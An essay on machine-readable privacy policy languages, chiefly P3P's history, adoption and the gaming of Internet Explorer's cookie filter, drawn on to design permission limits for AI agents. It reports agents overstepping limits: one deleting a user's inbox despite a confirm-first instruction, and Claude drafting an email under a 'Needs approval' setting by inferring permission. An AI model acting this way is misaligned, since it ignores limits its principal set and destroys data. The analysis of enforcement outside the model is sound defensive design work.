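# What machine-readable privacy policy languages teach about specifying AI agent permissions

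## What a permission policy has to do, and one example task

A machine-readable policy states what someone may, must or must not do with data or a service, in a form that software can parse and act on. An ordinary privacy notice gives similar information in prose for people, who rarely read it. Researchers and standards bodies have designed languages for machine-readable policies since the late 1990s. The best known is P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a format for websites to describe how they handle visitors' data. W3C, the main standards body for the web, made it an official recommendation in 2002 (W3C, 2002). *SoK*, a survey of the ways to express a privacy policy, compared 23 of these languages and concluded that most of the work on them, P3P aside, had little or no impact (Morel and Pardo, 2020).

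The problem arises again with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and act through tools on someone's behalf. A person who lets an agent into a mailbox or a payment account will want to limit what it does there, and since 2025 several groups have proposed formats for writing those limits down. The older languages are the best available evidence on how such formats fare. For each language or format, it matters who writes the policy, who benefits if it is true, what enforces it, and how anyone could find out about a breach.

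### Declaring, matching, enforcing and verifying

People want a policy to do four separate jobs, and a language that is good at one may be useless for another.

Declaring is the simplest function of a policy. An organisation publishes a description of its practice, for example that it collects telephone numbers and uses them only to complete an order. Matching compares that declaration with somebody's preference. Morel and Pardo give the example of a policy that allows research use for 7 days, which is stricter than one that allows research and advertising for 90 days. Software can work this out and accept the first policy on behalf of anyone who has already agreed to the second. Enforcing means that some component blocks a use the policy forbids or carries out an act it requires. Verifying means establishing afterwards, from evidence, whether the organisation kept to its policy.

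P3P shows how separate these jobs can be. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006), in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, explain the format through the example of Claudia, who is checking out at an online shop. The checkout page asks for her name, address, card number and telephone number. Her browser fetches the shop's policy for that page, which lists the current order as the only use of the data. In one version of the example, Claudia has set her browser to warn her only if a site wants her telephone number and would either share it or use it for something besides the order. The shop's policy declares neither practice, so no warning appears and she completes the purchase.

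Suppose the shop sells her number to a marketing firm the next day. The policy file is still well formed and still matches her preference, so her browser will again show no warning on her next visit. Cranor and colleagues' specification forbids false or misleading policies, but they acknowledge that it contains no technical mechanism for making sure that sites follow their policies. They rely on laws and self-regulatory programmes for that.

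Most of the later languages have a milder form of the same weakness. Morel and Pardo found that the typical language comes with an engine that evaluates requests for data as they arrive. Few provide a way to control what the recipient does next, such as checking that it deletes the data on time. Some languages require a log that a regulator could audit, but the log covers only the system that keeps it, not copies of the data sent elsewhere.

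### Agents, principals and the authority they pass on

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, defines an AI agent as a language model combined with other components that let it call and execute external tools. The model reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes the outcome and repeats these steps until it has finished. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request for an outside system to read, write, send or pay. A tool call to an airline might contain the name of an operation, a flight number and the passenger's details.

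An agent acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. Delegation is the principal's grant of limited authority to the agent, and the scope of the grant is the set of actions and data it covers. The agent may in turn re-delegate, passing part of the work and some of its authority to another agent, called a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires the agent to grant access only to the resources the sub-task needs, and never its full set of powers. Scope alone does not specify purpose, the reason for which someone may use the data. Unless the policy also limits purpose, a grant to read a passport number covers reading it for a marketing survey as well as for a flight.

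Access control, the older discipline of deciding which users and programs may reach which data, supplies two more terms. The 2024 draft of XACML, a policy language from the standards consortium OASIS, separates the decision point, which evaluates a request against the policy, from the enforcement point, which asks for that decision and then carries out or blocks the request. A decision can include an obligation, which is something else the enforcement point should do when it acts on the decision. For an AI agent, the obvious place for an enforcement point is between the model and its tools. The model should not also be the decision point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) says that the system around the model must decide whether to allow what the model proposes.

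An incident from February 2026 shows what can happen without that separation. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had instructed an agent running on her own computer to ask for confirmation before acting. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything while Yue ran to the machine to stop it. Her rule was clear, but it seems to have existed only as text in the model's instructions, with no component outside the model to block deletions she had not confirmed.

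### The trip task

A small errand shows most of the difficulties. A traveller has a meeting in another city and asks an AI agent to arrange the trip. The agent may read the traveller's mail and calendar to find out where and when the meeting is. It may book a trip for at most 600 euros in total. It may use the traveller's passport number only for the booking, and must delete the number within 24 hours. It may give a sub-agent the travel dates and nothing else. It must ask the traveller before paying.

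These rules need two more details before software can apply them. The 24 hours start when the assistant first reads the passport number. The deletion covers all of the assistant's own copies, wherever they are stored, but not the airline's passenger record, which the airline will keep for its own reasons.

| Rule | Kind of rule | What a checker would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail and calendar to plan the trip | Permission, limited by purpose | Each read request, and the reason for it |
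| Spend at most 600 euros | Limit on a permission | The amount of this payment and of all earlier ones |
| Use the passport number for the booking only | Limit on purpose | Everywhere the number goes after the assistant has read it |
| Delete the passport number within 24 hours | Obligation with a deadline | Every copy, including notes, memory and logs |
| Give a sub-agent the dates and nothing else | Limit on re-delegation | The whole message to the sub-agent |
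| Ask before paying | Obligation before an act | The traveller's answer, tied to this particular payment |

The rules on spending, the sub-agent and asking first are easier to enforce because each concerns an outgoing message, which an enforcement point can stop. Even these rules can fail, since a check that looks at one payment at a time will allow two payments of 400 euros. The passport rules are harder because they concern what happens after the assistant legitimately has the number.

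The traveller, not the company that sells the assistant, has to write at least some of these rules. Michael and Roesner give the example of a vendor that blocks its agents from sending passport details to any site except recognised airlines. That rule would hinder a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and it would not protect a customer who never wants to share their passport number.

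### When the agent chooses its own steps

A conventional booking program would raise few of these problems. Its developer knows which calendar fields it reads and which reservation system it contacts, and can grant it access to only those. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means each program gets only the access its work requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A narrow grant may leave the assistant unable to finish the booking, while a broad one gives it access to ten years of correspondence to book one flight.

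The trip task contains a case of the narrow kind. A sub-agent that searches for hotels needs both the city and the dates, but the traveller's rule withholds the city. The assistant can do the search itself or ask the traveller for a wider grant. It must not share the city on the assumption that the traveller would not mind.

With a chatbot, a filter on the final answer could catch sensitive data before it got out. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, argues that such a filter is not enough for agents, because the data passes through many intermediate steps that the user never sees. The passport number could turn up in a search query, the details of a tool call, the assistant's working notes, or a memory store that the assistant consults again next month. Keeping it in the memory store would break the deletion rule even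 if no outsider received it.

Failed attempts make the traveller's rule harder to apply. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one delegated task may involve many sub-actions, some of which fail and set off fallbacks, each exposing different data to different parties. If one airline's site takes the passport details and then rejects the card, the assistant may turn to a second airline. If that booking succeeds, two companies hold the passport number for a single booking. The rule does not settle whether the first disclosure was "for the booking", a question that a developer who had fixed the sequence of steps beforehand would at least have anticipated. The same paper describes a related problem with withdrawing consent. If the traveller calls off the trip midway through the task, a sub-agent may carry on as though the consent still held.

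For these reasons, the limits have to stay in place when the agent changes its plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends this, and also recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A traveller who writes "try to find something cheaper" changes the request without loosening the passport rule.

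Commercial agents did not reliably distinguish the two when Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026. They set a mail tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An unsent draft does little harm, but a payment made on the same reasoning would break the last rule of the trip task. They could observe these products only from outside, so how the approvals work internally remains unknown.

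Booth and colleagues limit their planned project to agents inside enterprises, reasoning that an organisation can keep more control and visibility there. The trip task is outside that scope. The traveller, the company that runs the assistant, the airline and the operator of the sub-agent may be four separate parties, and none of them can inspect all the machines involved.

### What "machine-readable" means

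People use the term "machine-readable" loosely. Vaughan (2026) tries to define it precisely in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*. This is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. No IETF working group has produced or adopted it, and it is not a standard. Vaughan works at the Common Crawl Foundation, which crawls the web at large scale. Most of the examples concern crawlers and website terms, but the definitions are general enough to apply to a traveller's instructions too.

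Vaughan treats two properties as the core, because anyone can assess them from the policy text alone:

- **Parseable:** there is a grammar or schema by which every conforming program recovers the same structure. Legal prose inside a JSON file, a common format for structured data, fails this test. The wrapper parses and the prose remains an opaque string.
- **Interpretable:** each term resolves to a published, identified definition. A field that someone has named "may_train" means whatever a reader guesses, whereas "train-ai" in a draft IETF vocabulary has a meaning fixed in a specification.

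The other three depend on the situation in which someone uses the policy:

- **Discoverable:** software can find the policy from the address of the resource by a general method, as crawlers find a site's robots.txt file at a fixed location.
- **Actionable:** the policy yields a definite answer for the action at hand. "Training forbidden" settles whether a program may train on a page and leaves open whether it may index it. "Use must be fair" settles nothing.
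- **Verifiable:** software can establish that the policy comes from a party with the authority to issue it, and that nobody has altered it.

Vaughan sets no minimum score and warns against ignoring a policy merely because it lacks one of the five properties. The list is useful for locating a policy's faults. "Ask before paying" is actionable when the assistant is about to pay, but it leaves unclear whether the assistant must ask before reserving a fare that costs nothing today and is charged tomorrow. "For the booking only" is interpretable only if the assistant and the airline share a definition of a booking. Discovery is also awkward because a traveller, unlike a website, generally has no address at which to publish a policy, so the rules would have to be sent with the request.

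A language model can read "ask before paying" without a formal notation, but Vaughan excludes this approach. One objection is that a crawler cannot interpret the terms of billions of pages one by one, which hardly matters for a traveller with six rules. The traveller does have to worry that a model may give different answers to the same question, and that hostile text can push it towards a permissive reading. As a compromise, people can write their rules in ordinary language and have software turn them into a stricter form. Six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey accept rules in natural language, and two of those six by default enforce the result with ordinary code instead of a model's judgement.

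Vaughan uses "verifiable" in a much narrower sense than checking that someone kept a promise. A digital signature on the traveller's policy would let the airline confirm that the traveller issued it and that the assistant had not raised the limit to 900 euros. It would not show whether the assistant had deleted the passport number.

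## The P3P standard and why few websites adopted it

P3P grew out of PICS, a W3C format for labelling web content that people used mostly to mark which pages were suitable for children. Cranor (2002), who chaired the group that wrote the P3P specification, recounts this history in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* and notes that PICS started mainly as an alternative to legislation such as the US Communications Decency Act. In 1995 some of those working on PICS began to discuss labels for privacy. In June 1996 Paul Resnick, a co-chair of the PICS work, took the idea to a workshop at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices. He suggested that labels could describe how a site handles data, and that software could negotiate with the site on a visitor's behalf. Some privacy advocates there warned that the scheme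 would need laws and enforcement behind it.

That autumn the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, brought together AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, America Online and others to draft a vocabulary. W3C made P3P an official project in May 1997. Data protection authorities from France, Ontario, Schleswig-Holstein and Hong Kong joined the working groups or attended their meetings. After the European Commission suggested in 1998 that policies should cover what happens when a site violates them, the designers added a section on disputes and remedies. W3C issued the finished standard on 16 April 2002.

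By then the designers had removed automated negotiation, the part of P3P that many of them had found most exciting. Originally the browser and the site were to exchange offers and counter-offers. The working group first cut this to a single round, in which the site listed all its offers and the browser picked one, and then dropped it altogether. Cranor's *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012) attributes the decision mainly to the extra complexity and a lack of interest from industry. Without negotiation, a company could adopt P3P by placing a few files on an ordinary web server.

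Negotiation also might not have helped consumers. According to Cranor's later summary, a theoretical analysis she and Resnick published in 2000 showed that negotiation would probably encourage sites to adopt strategies that did nothing for consumers' privacy. This could happen if a site would accept either of two policies, because it would have a reason to offer the more intrusive one first and keep the other for browsers that refused. Visitors who never changed their settings would then get the more intrusive policy, even though the site was willing to offer the better one.

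Roger Clarke, a privacy consultant who had taken part in the working group, wrote in *P3P Re-visited* (2001) that the finished P3P was only a "privacy policy declaration" standard, a fraction of what it was meant to be.

The working group then drafted version 1.1, with clearer definitions and some new terms, but companies had stopped taking part. W3C closed the group in 2006 and published the unfinished draft that November as a note, which is not an official standard. Cranor and colleagues wrote in the note that the group lacked the support from implementers to go further. W3C retired the note on 30 August 2018, and its *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists version 1.0 as retired too.

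### How a browser finds, reads and matches a policy

When someone opens a travel site in a browser that supports P3P, the browser first requests the policy reference file from a fixed address, /w3c/p3p.xml. This file lists the parts of the site and the policy that applies to each. For example, the home page and the checkout page might have different policies. A site could also give the file's location in a page or in the HTTP headers sent with it. While fetching these files, the browser is supposed to send as little data as possible, because it has not yet checked how the site will use that data.

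The browser then fetches the page's policy, which is written in XML, a text format that marks each piece of information with a named tag. The opening part identifies the company, links to its ordinary privacy notice, and gives the visitor's options for seeing their own data and settling disputes. The rest consists of one or more statements, each of which covers a set of data that the site treats the same way and records the site's answers to four multiple-choice questions about it.

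| Question | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of data is it? | 17 categories | Physical contact details, health information, government-issued identifiers |
| What is it for? | 12 purposes | The current activity, site administration, telephone marketing |
| Who receives it? | 6 recipient types | The site and its agents, delivery services, unrelated third parties |
| How long does the site keep it? | 5 retention types | No longer than the interaction, as long as the purpose requires, indefinitely |

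For most purposes and recipients, the site can add that the practice happens only if the visitor opts in, or that it happens unless the visitor opts out. Under the specification, a site that leaves out a purpose, such as telephone marketing, represents that it will not use the data for that purpose.

The visitor's software compares a site's P3P policy with the visitor's preferences. W3C published a companion language, APPEL, for writing those preferences as rules about P3P policies. Few people would write such rules by hand, so AT&T's Privacy Bird, an add-on for Internet Explorer, generated them from a menu of twelve conditions. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) describes the add-on's three preset levels. The low setting warned about the use of health information for analysis or marketing, the sharing of health information, and marketing lists that people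 could not leave. The medium setting added three more conditions, including the sharing of financial or personally identifiable information, and the high setting used all twelve.

To apply a rule about sharing health information, the software looked for a statement that listed both the health category and an outside recipient. If it found one, the bird in the browser's title bar turned red. A green bird meant that the policy matched the visitor's preferences, and a yellow one meant that the site had no P3P policy.

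### The travel site's side of the trip task

Say that the travel site sells tickets for several airlines and needs the traveller's passport number to issue one. Its statement about that number could look like this:

```xml
<STATEMENT>
  <CONSEQUENCE>We pass your passport number to the airline
    so that it can issue your ticket.</CONSEQUENCE>
  <PURPOSE><current/></PURPOSE>
  <RECIPIENT><ours/><other-recipient/></RECIPIENT>
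  <RETENTION><stated-purpose/></RETENTION>
  <DATA-GROUP>
    <DATA ref="#dynamic.miscdata">
      <CATEGORIES><government/></CATEGORIES>
    </DATA>
  </DATA-GROUP>
</STATEMENT>
```

The purpose line is close to the traveller's rule that the number is for the booking only, because the code "current" covers completing the activity for which the visitor provided the data. The data line is less precise, because the category of government-issued identifiers would also fit a tax number. Only the human-readable sentence at the top mentions a passport.

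The recipient line describes the airline poorly. The airline is not the travel site's agent, since it keeps its own passenger record. The code "same" is for companies that follow equivalent practices, and "unrelated" is for those whose practices the site does not know. The policy here uses "other-recipient", which is for companies that may use the data differently but remain accountable to the site. That overstates a ticket seller's control over an airline. Cranor and colleagues acknowledge in their specification that, apart from delivery services, it has no code for the outside firms that help complete a transaction, and they tell sites to choose the nearest match.

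The statement also cannot contain a deadline. A site that uses "stated-purpose" must have a timetable for destroying the data, but it puts the timetable in the ordinary privacy notice, where the browser cannot read it. If the travel site promised to delete the number within 24 hours, software could not tell that promise from one to delete it within a year.

P3P cannot express most of the traveller's other rules. The format describes what a site does with data, so it has no terms for a limit of 600 euros or for asking before a payment. A P3P statement also covers only the site that publishes it. The traveller's assistant could read the statement and decide whether to give the site the passport number, but the statement would not restrict the assistant, which has the mail, the calendar and its own copy of the number. A traveller could use a preference file to refuse certain sites, but could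 not send a site their own terms.

### Too complicated and not expressive enough

The working group argued at length over how much detail to include, such as how to classify the recipients of data. Some members thought that people only want to know whether a site shares their data. Company representatives replied that firms share data for many reasons, and that visitors might mind some less than others. The group considered separate codes for parent companies, subsidiaries, business partners, companies with similar practices and companies with unknown ones. At one point Cranor counted about three dozen proposed recipient types, but the group compromised on six. When Cranor later built tools that displayed P3P policies to users, she found no use for showing more than three.

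Critics called P3P's vocabulary too complicated, but also not expressive enough for companies to describe their practices accurately. Both complaints can be fair, because visitors and companies care about different details. Some companies objected that P3P exposed the "gory detail" of what they did. Cranor remarks that few of those who wanted more expressiveness could point to a concrete case where they needed it. The airline in the trip task seems to be such a case. A seventh recipient type would fix it, but would make the list longer for everybody else.

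The long lists confused the people writing the policies. P3P has four purposes for building profiles of visitors, which differ by whether the profile is identified or pseudonymous and whether it is used for analysis or decisions. A fifth covers adjusting a page during a single visit without keeping a profile. Another purpose, "historical", is meant for records that an existing law or policy requires someone to preserve for social history, but ordinary commercial sites used it.

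Cranor and colleagues measured the confusion in their 2007 study. Students read the ordinary privacy notices of 21 popular sites that also had P3P policies and coded each notice by answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared these codes with the sites' P3P policies and found more than 200 conflicts. Every site had at least one conflict over purposes, and most of the purpose conflicts involved the profiling and tailoring codes. Eleven sites had chosen a retention code that requires a timetable for destroying data, but none of the 21 notices contained one.

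Confusing codes do not explain every error. The bank Wachovia let people open accounts online, but according to its P3P policy, it collected no contact information or government-issued identifiers. Its ordinary privacy notice stated that the bank did not publish a P3P policy, and customer service staff said the same when the researchers emailed them. Perhaps someone had set up the file and nobody else at the bank knew about it.

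Mistakes like these undermined the matching. At Privacy Bird's medium setting, seven of the 21 sites avoided a warning that their ordinary notices would have triggered. Cranor and colleagues still considered P3P generally useful for telling good policies from bad, since most individual errors did not change a site's overall result. But if the ordinary notices were accurate, a visitor using the medium setting would have been misinformed about a third of these popular sites. Neither the researchers nor a browser could determine whether the P3P policy or the ordinary notice was true.

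### How many sites published a policy

When W3C issued the standard, Cranor told InternetNews, in *Finally, Agreement on P3P*, that six of the top 10 websites and 30 percent of the top 100 already had P3P. Further down the rankings the figures were much lower. In 2003 Byers, Cranor and Kormann ran the first automated survey, covering ten lists with 5,856 different sites between them. Cranor and colleagues checked the same lists again in February 2006. These are the shares of reachable sites that had a policy, for some of the lists and for all ten together:

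| Sites | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 2.1% | 32.4% |
| News | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| For children | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Online shopping | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Top 500 by number of visitors | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Random sample of corporate sites | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| All ten lists | 10.2% | 13.6% |

Most of the overall rise came from government sites. The percentages imply that about 148 more sites had P3P policies in 2006 than in 2003, and government sites accounted for about 97 of that increase. The E-Government Act of 2002 required agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies, and P3P was the only standard for doing so. Adoption fell slightly among shopping sites and in the random corporate sample.

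Lists of popular sites may not reflect what people come across, so Cranor and colleagues also ran about 20,000 real search queries through three search engines in the summer of 2005. About 10 percent of the top-20 results had a P3P policy, compared with 21 percent for a separate set of 940 product searches. Even these rates somewhat overstate P3P's adoption. Yahoo's policy accounted for 28 percent of the results with P3P in the general searches, partly because the company automatically attached it to the sites of its web-hosting customers. The researchers thought this was a mistake, since a customer's practices might differ from Yahoo's.

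A further count in 2006 sorted nearly 17,000 sites by subject. P3P adoption was highest among shopping sites, at 15 percent, followed by government sites at 13 percent and news sites at 12 percent. It was 9 percent among banks, 2 percent among blogs and half a percent among educational sites.

Other teams published studies in 2007, and their results depended heavily on which sites they sampled. Cranor and colleagues report that a web crawler that started from popular addresses and visited mostly commercial sites found P3P on around 25 percent of them. Reay and colleagues at the University of Alberta found P3P on 34 percent of British sites, whereas Cranor's team found it on about 3 percent. Neither figure is good evidence of adoption in Britain, because the Alberta lists contained only 32 British sites and Cranor's team had gathered its sites mostly through English-language searches. No study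 in this group found P3P on a majority of the sites it sampled overall.

P3P adoption was still rising when W3C stopped work on the standard. Over eight weeks at the end of 2006, Cranor and colleagues found 470 new P3P policies among about 175,000 sites that had previously had none, while 70 existing policies on other sites disappeared or became unreachable. They predicted that adoption among the sites they were tracking would grow 27 percent over the following year. By then, the working group no longer had companies willing to work on the next version.

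### Why adoption stayed low

Cranor thinks the largest barrier was that companies had too little reason to adopt P3P. Sites had to write and maintain their policies, while visitors got most of the benefit of accurate ones. Companies with poor privacy practices would rather not publicise them, and even those with good practices might see only the extra work. The technology writer Esther Dyson had warned in 1997 that industry disclosure schemes often fail without strong pressure from government or the public. P3P had started during a burst of interest from Congress and the FTC, but Cranor writes that by 2002 that pressure had subsided and industry had largely lost interest.

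The government figures are the best evidence for this explanation. Agencies had to use the same vocabulary as other sites, and the same browsers read their policies, yet their adoption rose fifteenfold once a law required it. Even with this requirement, two-thirds of the government sites on the list had no P3P policy in 2006.

Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, blamed the browser makers instead. "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure," he told Out-Law News (2009). By Wenning's account, sites had supplied the information and the browsers did nothing with it. Internet Explorer and Netscape 7 did support P3P, but mainly to filter cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. To read a site's policy, users had to find it in a menu. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported P3P. The standard did not oblige them to because, as Clarke complained,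 it set no minimum requirements for browsers. He thought the designers had left these out to avoid constraining competition between browser makers.

Some evidence suggests that a better display would have mattered. Cranor's team built a shopping search engine that showed a small privacy meter beside each result, generated from the site's P3P policy. They invited 89 people to a laboratory to buy two items with their own credit cards, and arranged the prices so that the sites with the best policies charged the most. Without the meter, most participants bought from the cheapest site. With it, a significant number paid extra for better privacy, especially when buying the more sensitive item. Because every shopper used a purpose-built tool in a laboratory, the test shows that people can respond to such information, but not that they would have sought it out.

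Wenning's explanation is hard to separate from Cranor's, because browser makers also needed a reason to act. About nine in ten search results lacked a P3P policy, so a prominent privacy display would usually have had nothing to show. Site owners, in turn, had little to gain from a policy that no visitor would see. Pressure on either group might have changed this, but there was little on either after 2002.

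P3P's complexity probably reduced the accuracy of policies more than their number. IBM offered a free policy editor, and sites needed no new server software. Cranor judged P3P not very complicated compared with other protocols, although she had watched her own students make mistakes when building P3P tools. Legal risk may have discouraged some companies, but none of the studies tested this. At a W3C workshop in November 2002, officials from the European Commission, Ontario and New York said that a P3P policy was as binding as an ordinary notice, so a lawyer could reasonably prefer a vague paragraph to a precise code that might turn out to be wrong.

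Some privacy advocates made a more basic objection that P3P helped industry put off legislation. Jason Catlett, who ran the privacy company Junkbusters, wrote an open letter to the designers in 1999. By Clarke's account, Catlett saw P3P as part of an effort by direct marketers to turn privacy from a right into a consumer preference, and proposed that the name really stood for "Pretext for Privacy Procrastination". Supporters replied in 2000 that they intended P3P to complement privacy law and other regulation, and had never meant it as a substitute. That August, privacy commissioners from five German states and Zurich welcomed P3P as useful but said it was not sufficient without precise laws and effective monitoring.

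The supporters' reply is about what the designers intended, but Catlett's complaint was about how companies were using their work. Companies joined when Congress and the FTC were threatening to act and drifted away when the threat faded, which fits that complaint. But companies would do the same with any voluntary scheme they supported to please a regulator, whether or not it delayed a law. If P3P had been a major obstacle to legislation, its decline should have made legislation easier, yet in 2012, six years after the working group closed, the United States still had no comprehensive data protection law. P3P was therefore probably not the main obstacle, though it could still have been a handy excuse around 2000.

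Advertising networks did have a commercial reason to adopt P3P, because Internet Explorer 6 blocked their cookies by default unless they sent an acceptable summary of their privacy policies. Many of the summaries that companies sent to get past this block were false.

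## How Internet Explorer's cookie filter rewarded false policies

In March 2001, a year before W3C finished P3P, Microsoft (2001) announced that Internet Explorer 6 would use the format to filter cookies based on who set them and what the accompanying policy declared. When someone visits a travel site, cookies from that site are first-party cookies. If the page also shows a banner from an advertising network, the network can set a third-party cookie. A network with banners on many sites can use these cookies to follow a person from one site to the next. The filter treated third-party cookies more strictly than first-party ones.

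### Compact policies and the default rule

Fetching a full P3P policy takes several requests, so P3P also has a shorter format for cookies, called a compact policy. This is a row of short codes, or tokens, that the site sends in an HTTP header along with the cookie. W3C's draft of version 1.1 gives this example:

```
NON DSP ADM DEV PSD IVDo OUR IND STP PHY PRE NAV UNI
```

"NON" means visitors cannot see the data the company holds about them. "OUR" means the company and its agents receive the data, and "IND" means the company may keep data indefinitely. The small "o" in "IVDo" means visitors can opt out of decisions based on information that identifies them. Compact policies are optional, but a site that sends one must write it in good faith, also publish a full policy, and keep both in effect as long as the cookie lasts.

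The row of tokens does not show which practices go together. In the full version of this example, the company keeps browsing records indefinitely but keeps the visitor's first name only as long as needed. From the compact version, a browser cannot match each retention period to its data. The draft added curly brackets to separate the groups, but Cranor notes that Internet Explorer never adopted them.

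*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), a Carnegie Mellon University study, describes how Internet Explorer filtered cookies at its default setting. The browser blocked every third-party cookie that came without a compact policy. If there was a policy, the browser searched it for combinations of tokens that Microsoft classed as unsatisfactory, which broadly meant collecting personally identifiable information without offering a choice. It blocked third-party cookies with such a combination and kept first-party ones only until the user closed the browser. It accepted third-party cookies whose policies contained no such combination.

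Internet Explorer made this decision without using the full policy. According to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*, the browser downloaded a full policy only when a user asked to see it.

Companies noticed the filter quickly. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* describes internal documents from America Online (AOL). In AOL's tests, the new browser had blocked the cookies behind AOL's banner ads and shown error pages instead. AOL could fix this by sending a header that the filter accepted.

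### Why a meaningless token passed

A site that leaves a practice out of its P3P policy is promising not to engage in it, so a site with a nearly empty policy is promising to do almost nothing. P3P also requires browsers to ignore tokens they don't recognise. Internet Explorer followed both rules but never checked that the required tokens were present. It found no unsatisfactory combination of tokens in a policy consisting of one made-up word, so it accepted the cookie.

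Internet Explorer blocked an advertising network's cookie if the network sent no policy, or if it truthfully declared that it profiled identifiable people without offering an opt-out. It accepted the cookie if the network sent gibberish. The assistant in the trip task would give sites the same incentive to send meaningless policies if it withheld the passport number from sites without a policy but accepted any policy that lacked certain forbidden terms.

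Browsers had a good reason to ignore unknown tokens, because sites' promises would be worthless if sites could change their meaning by inventing new codes. In August 2001 the lawyer Ben Wright asked a P3P mailing list about a new token, "DSA", that would let sites disavow legal liability for the rest of their compact policy. He hoped that browsers would skip the token and treat the cookie as usual (Wright, 2001). Reagle (2001), replying from W3C, defended ignoring unknown tokens and asked how anyone could otherwise have confidence in a P3P statement.

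That argument applies to an unknown token at the end of a complete policy, not to a policy that contains only unknown tokens. Microsoft could have ignored unknown tokens and still rejected policies that lacked the required ones.

### What the Carnegie Mellon study found

Leon and colleagues assembled 55,636 web addresses, most of them from the stored results of a privacy search engine that Cranor's team built. They added the 100 most-visited sites, 3,417 sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their software visited every address and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. They then checked the policies for errors that a program could find from the tokens alone.

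| Error | Policies | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tokens, which the standard does not define | 3,839 | 11.6% |
| Missing tokens, such as no purpose or no type of data | 6,402 | 19.3% |
| Conflicting tokens (most common kind): analysis of identified people, but no identifying data | 3,977 | 12.0% |
| At least one error of any kind | 11,176 | 33.7% |

Some policies had errors in more than one class. The researchers did not count one harmless mistake, an unnecessary letter after the token for the current purpose. It was the only fault in another 5,295 policies.

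Six domains that hosted many sites accounted for nearly 40 percent of the faulty policies, with 2,575 on tripod.com alone, so the overall error rate does not mean that a third of website owners each made a bad decision. Counted by domain, the error rate was 24 percent.

Many invalid tokens were probably accidents, such as swapped letters or "CUS", a code for customisation that had appeared only in early drafts of P3P. Microsoft used "CUS" on its own main site. Other policies are hard to explain as accidents. Amazon's entire compact policy was "AMZN", and its film database's was "IMDB". Facebook's was "HONK" in 2009. By the time of the full study, Facebook had switched to "DSP LAW", two valid tokens that covered how disputes are resolved and gave no information about data.

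After the study came out, Facebook replaced these tokens with an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy. Google did much the same. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) reproduces Google's header, which begins "This is not a P3P policy!" and links to an explanation. A person could understand these messages, but the browser treated each word as an unknown token and accepted the cookie.

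Internet Explorer would have blocked third-party cookies under only 263 of the 11,176 faulty policies, or about 2 percent. It would have done the same under 118 of the 21,963 error-free policies, or about 0.5 percent. A site that sent any compact policy was therefore very likely to pass the filter.

Many sites had copied their policies. The string "CAO PSA OUR" appeared 2,756 times, accounting for nearly a quarter of the faulty policies, and the researchers traced it to a Microsoft support page. Microsoft had recommended it as a workaround because Internet Explorer treated a framed page as third-party content even when it came from the same server as the page around it, which could break a site's own login or shopping cart. The string lacked the required tokens for retention and types of data. Microsoft removed the support page shortly after the study appeared.

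Programmers shared similar advice. *P3P sucks* (2007), a post on Marco.org, explained the workaround to "any web developer unfortunate enough" to need cookies from a framed page on another domain. Many people who used false policies were probably trying to make a page work, not to track anybody.

Only 21 percent of the sites with compact policies had the full policy that the standard requires. The figure was 27 percent for sites whose compact policies had no errors and 10 percent for sites whose compact policies had errors. Leon and colleagues take this difference as some evidence that sites posted many of the faulty policies to keep Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies.

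Of the 391 sites with both a TRUSTe privacy seal and a compact policy, 134 (34 percent) had errors in the policy, almost exactly the rate for the whole sample. TRUSTe's president, Fran Maier, acknowledged that the company did not check P3P in its routine reviews and did not expect to start. Advertising networks did better, with errors in only one of the 11 compact policies that the researchers found. But these policies accompanied cookies that recorded a person's decision to opt out, and the networks may have taken more care with those policies than with the ones for their tracking cookies.

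### Errors that software could not find

A compact policy can be complete and consistent but still false. Another popular string came from a 2002 post on a blog run by the technical publisher O'Reilly, which promised that the string would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times, more often than Microsoft's, and passed every test that Leon and colleagues ran. It made up one in five of the policies they counted as error-free.

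The researchers looked for ordinary privacy notices on 30 of the sites using this string. Fifteen had none, and five had notices that did not mention cookies. None of the other ten sites' notices matched the tokens. The researchers also read the notices of 11 very popular sites whose compact policies had errors. One of these sites, the video site Hulu, declared in its compact policy that it kept no identifying information with its cookies, but in its ordinary notice it reserved the right to link cookies to such information.

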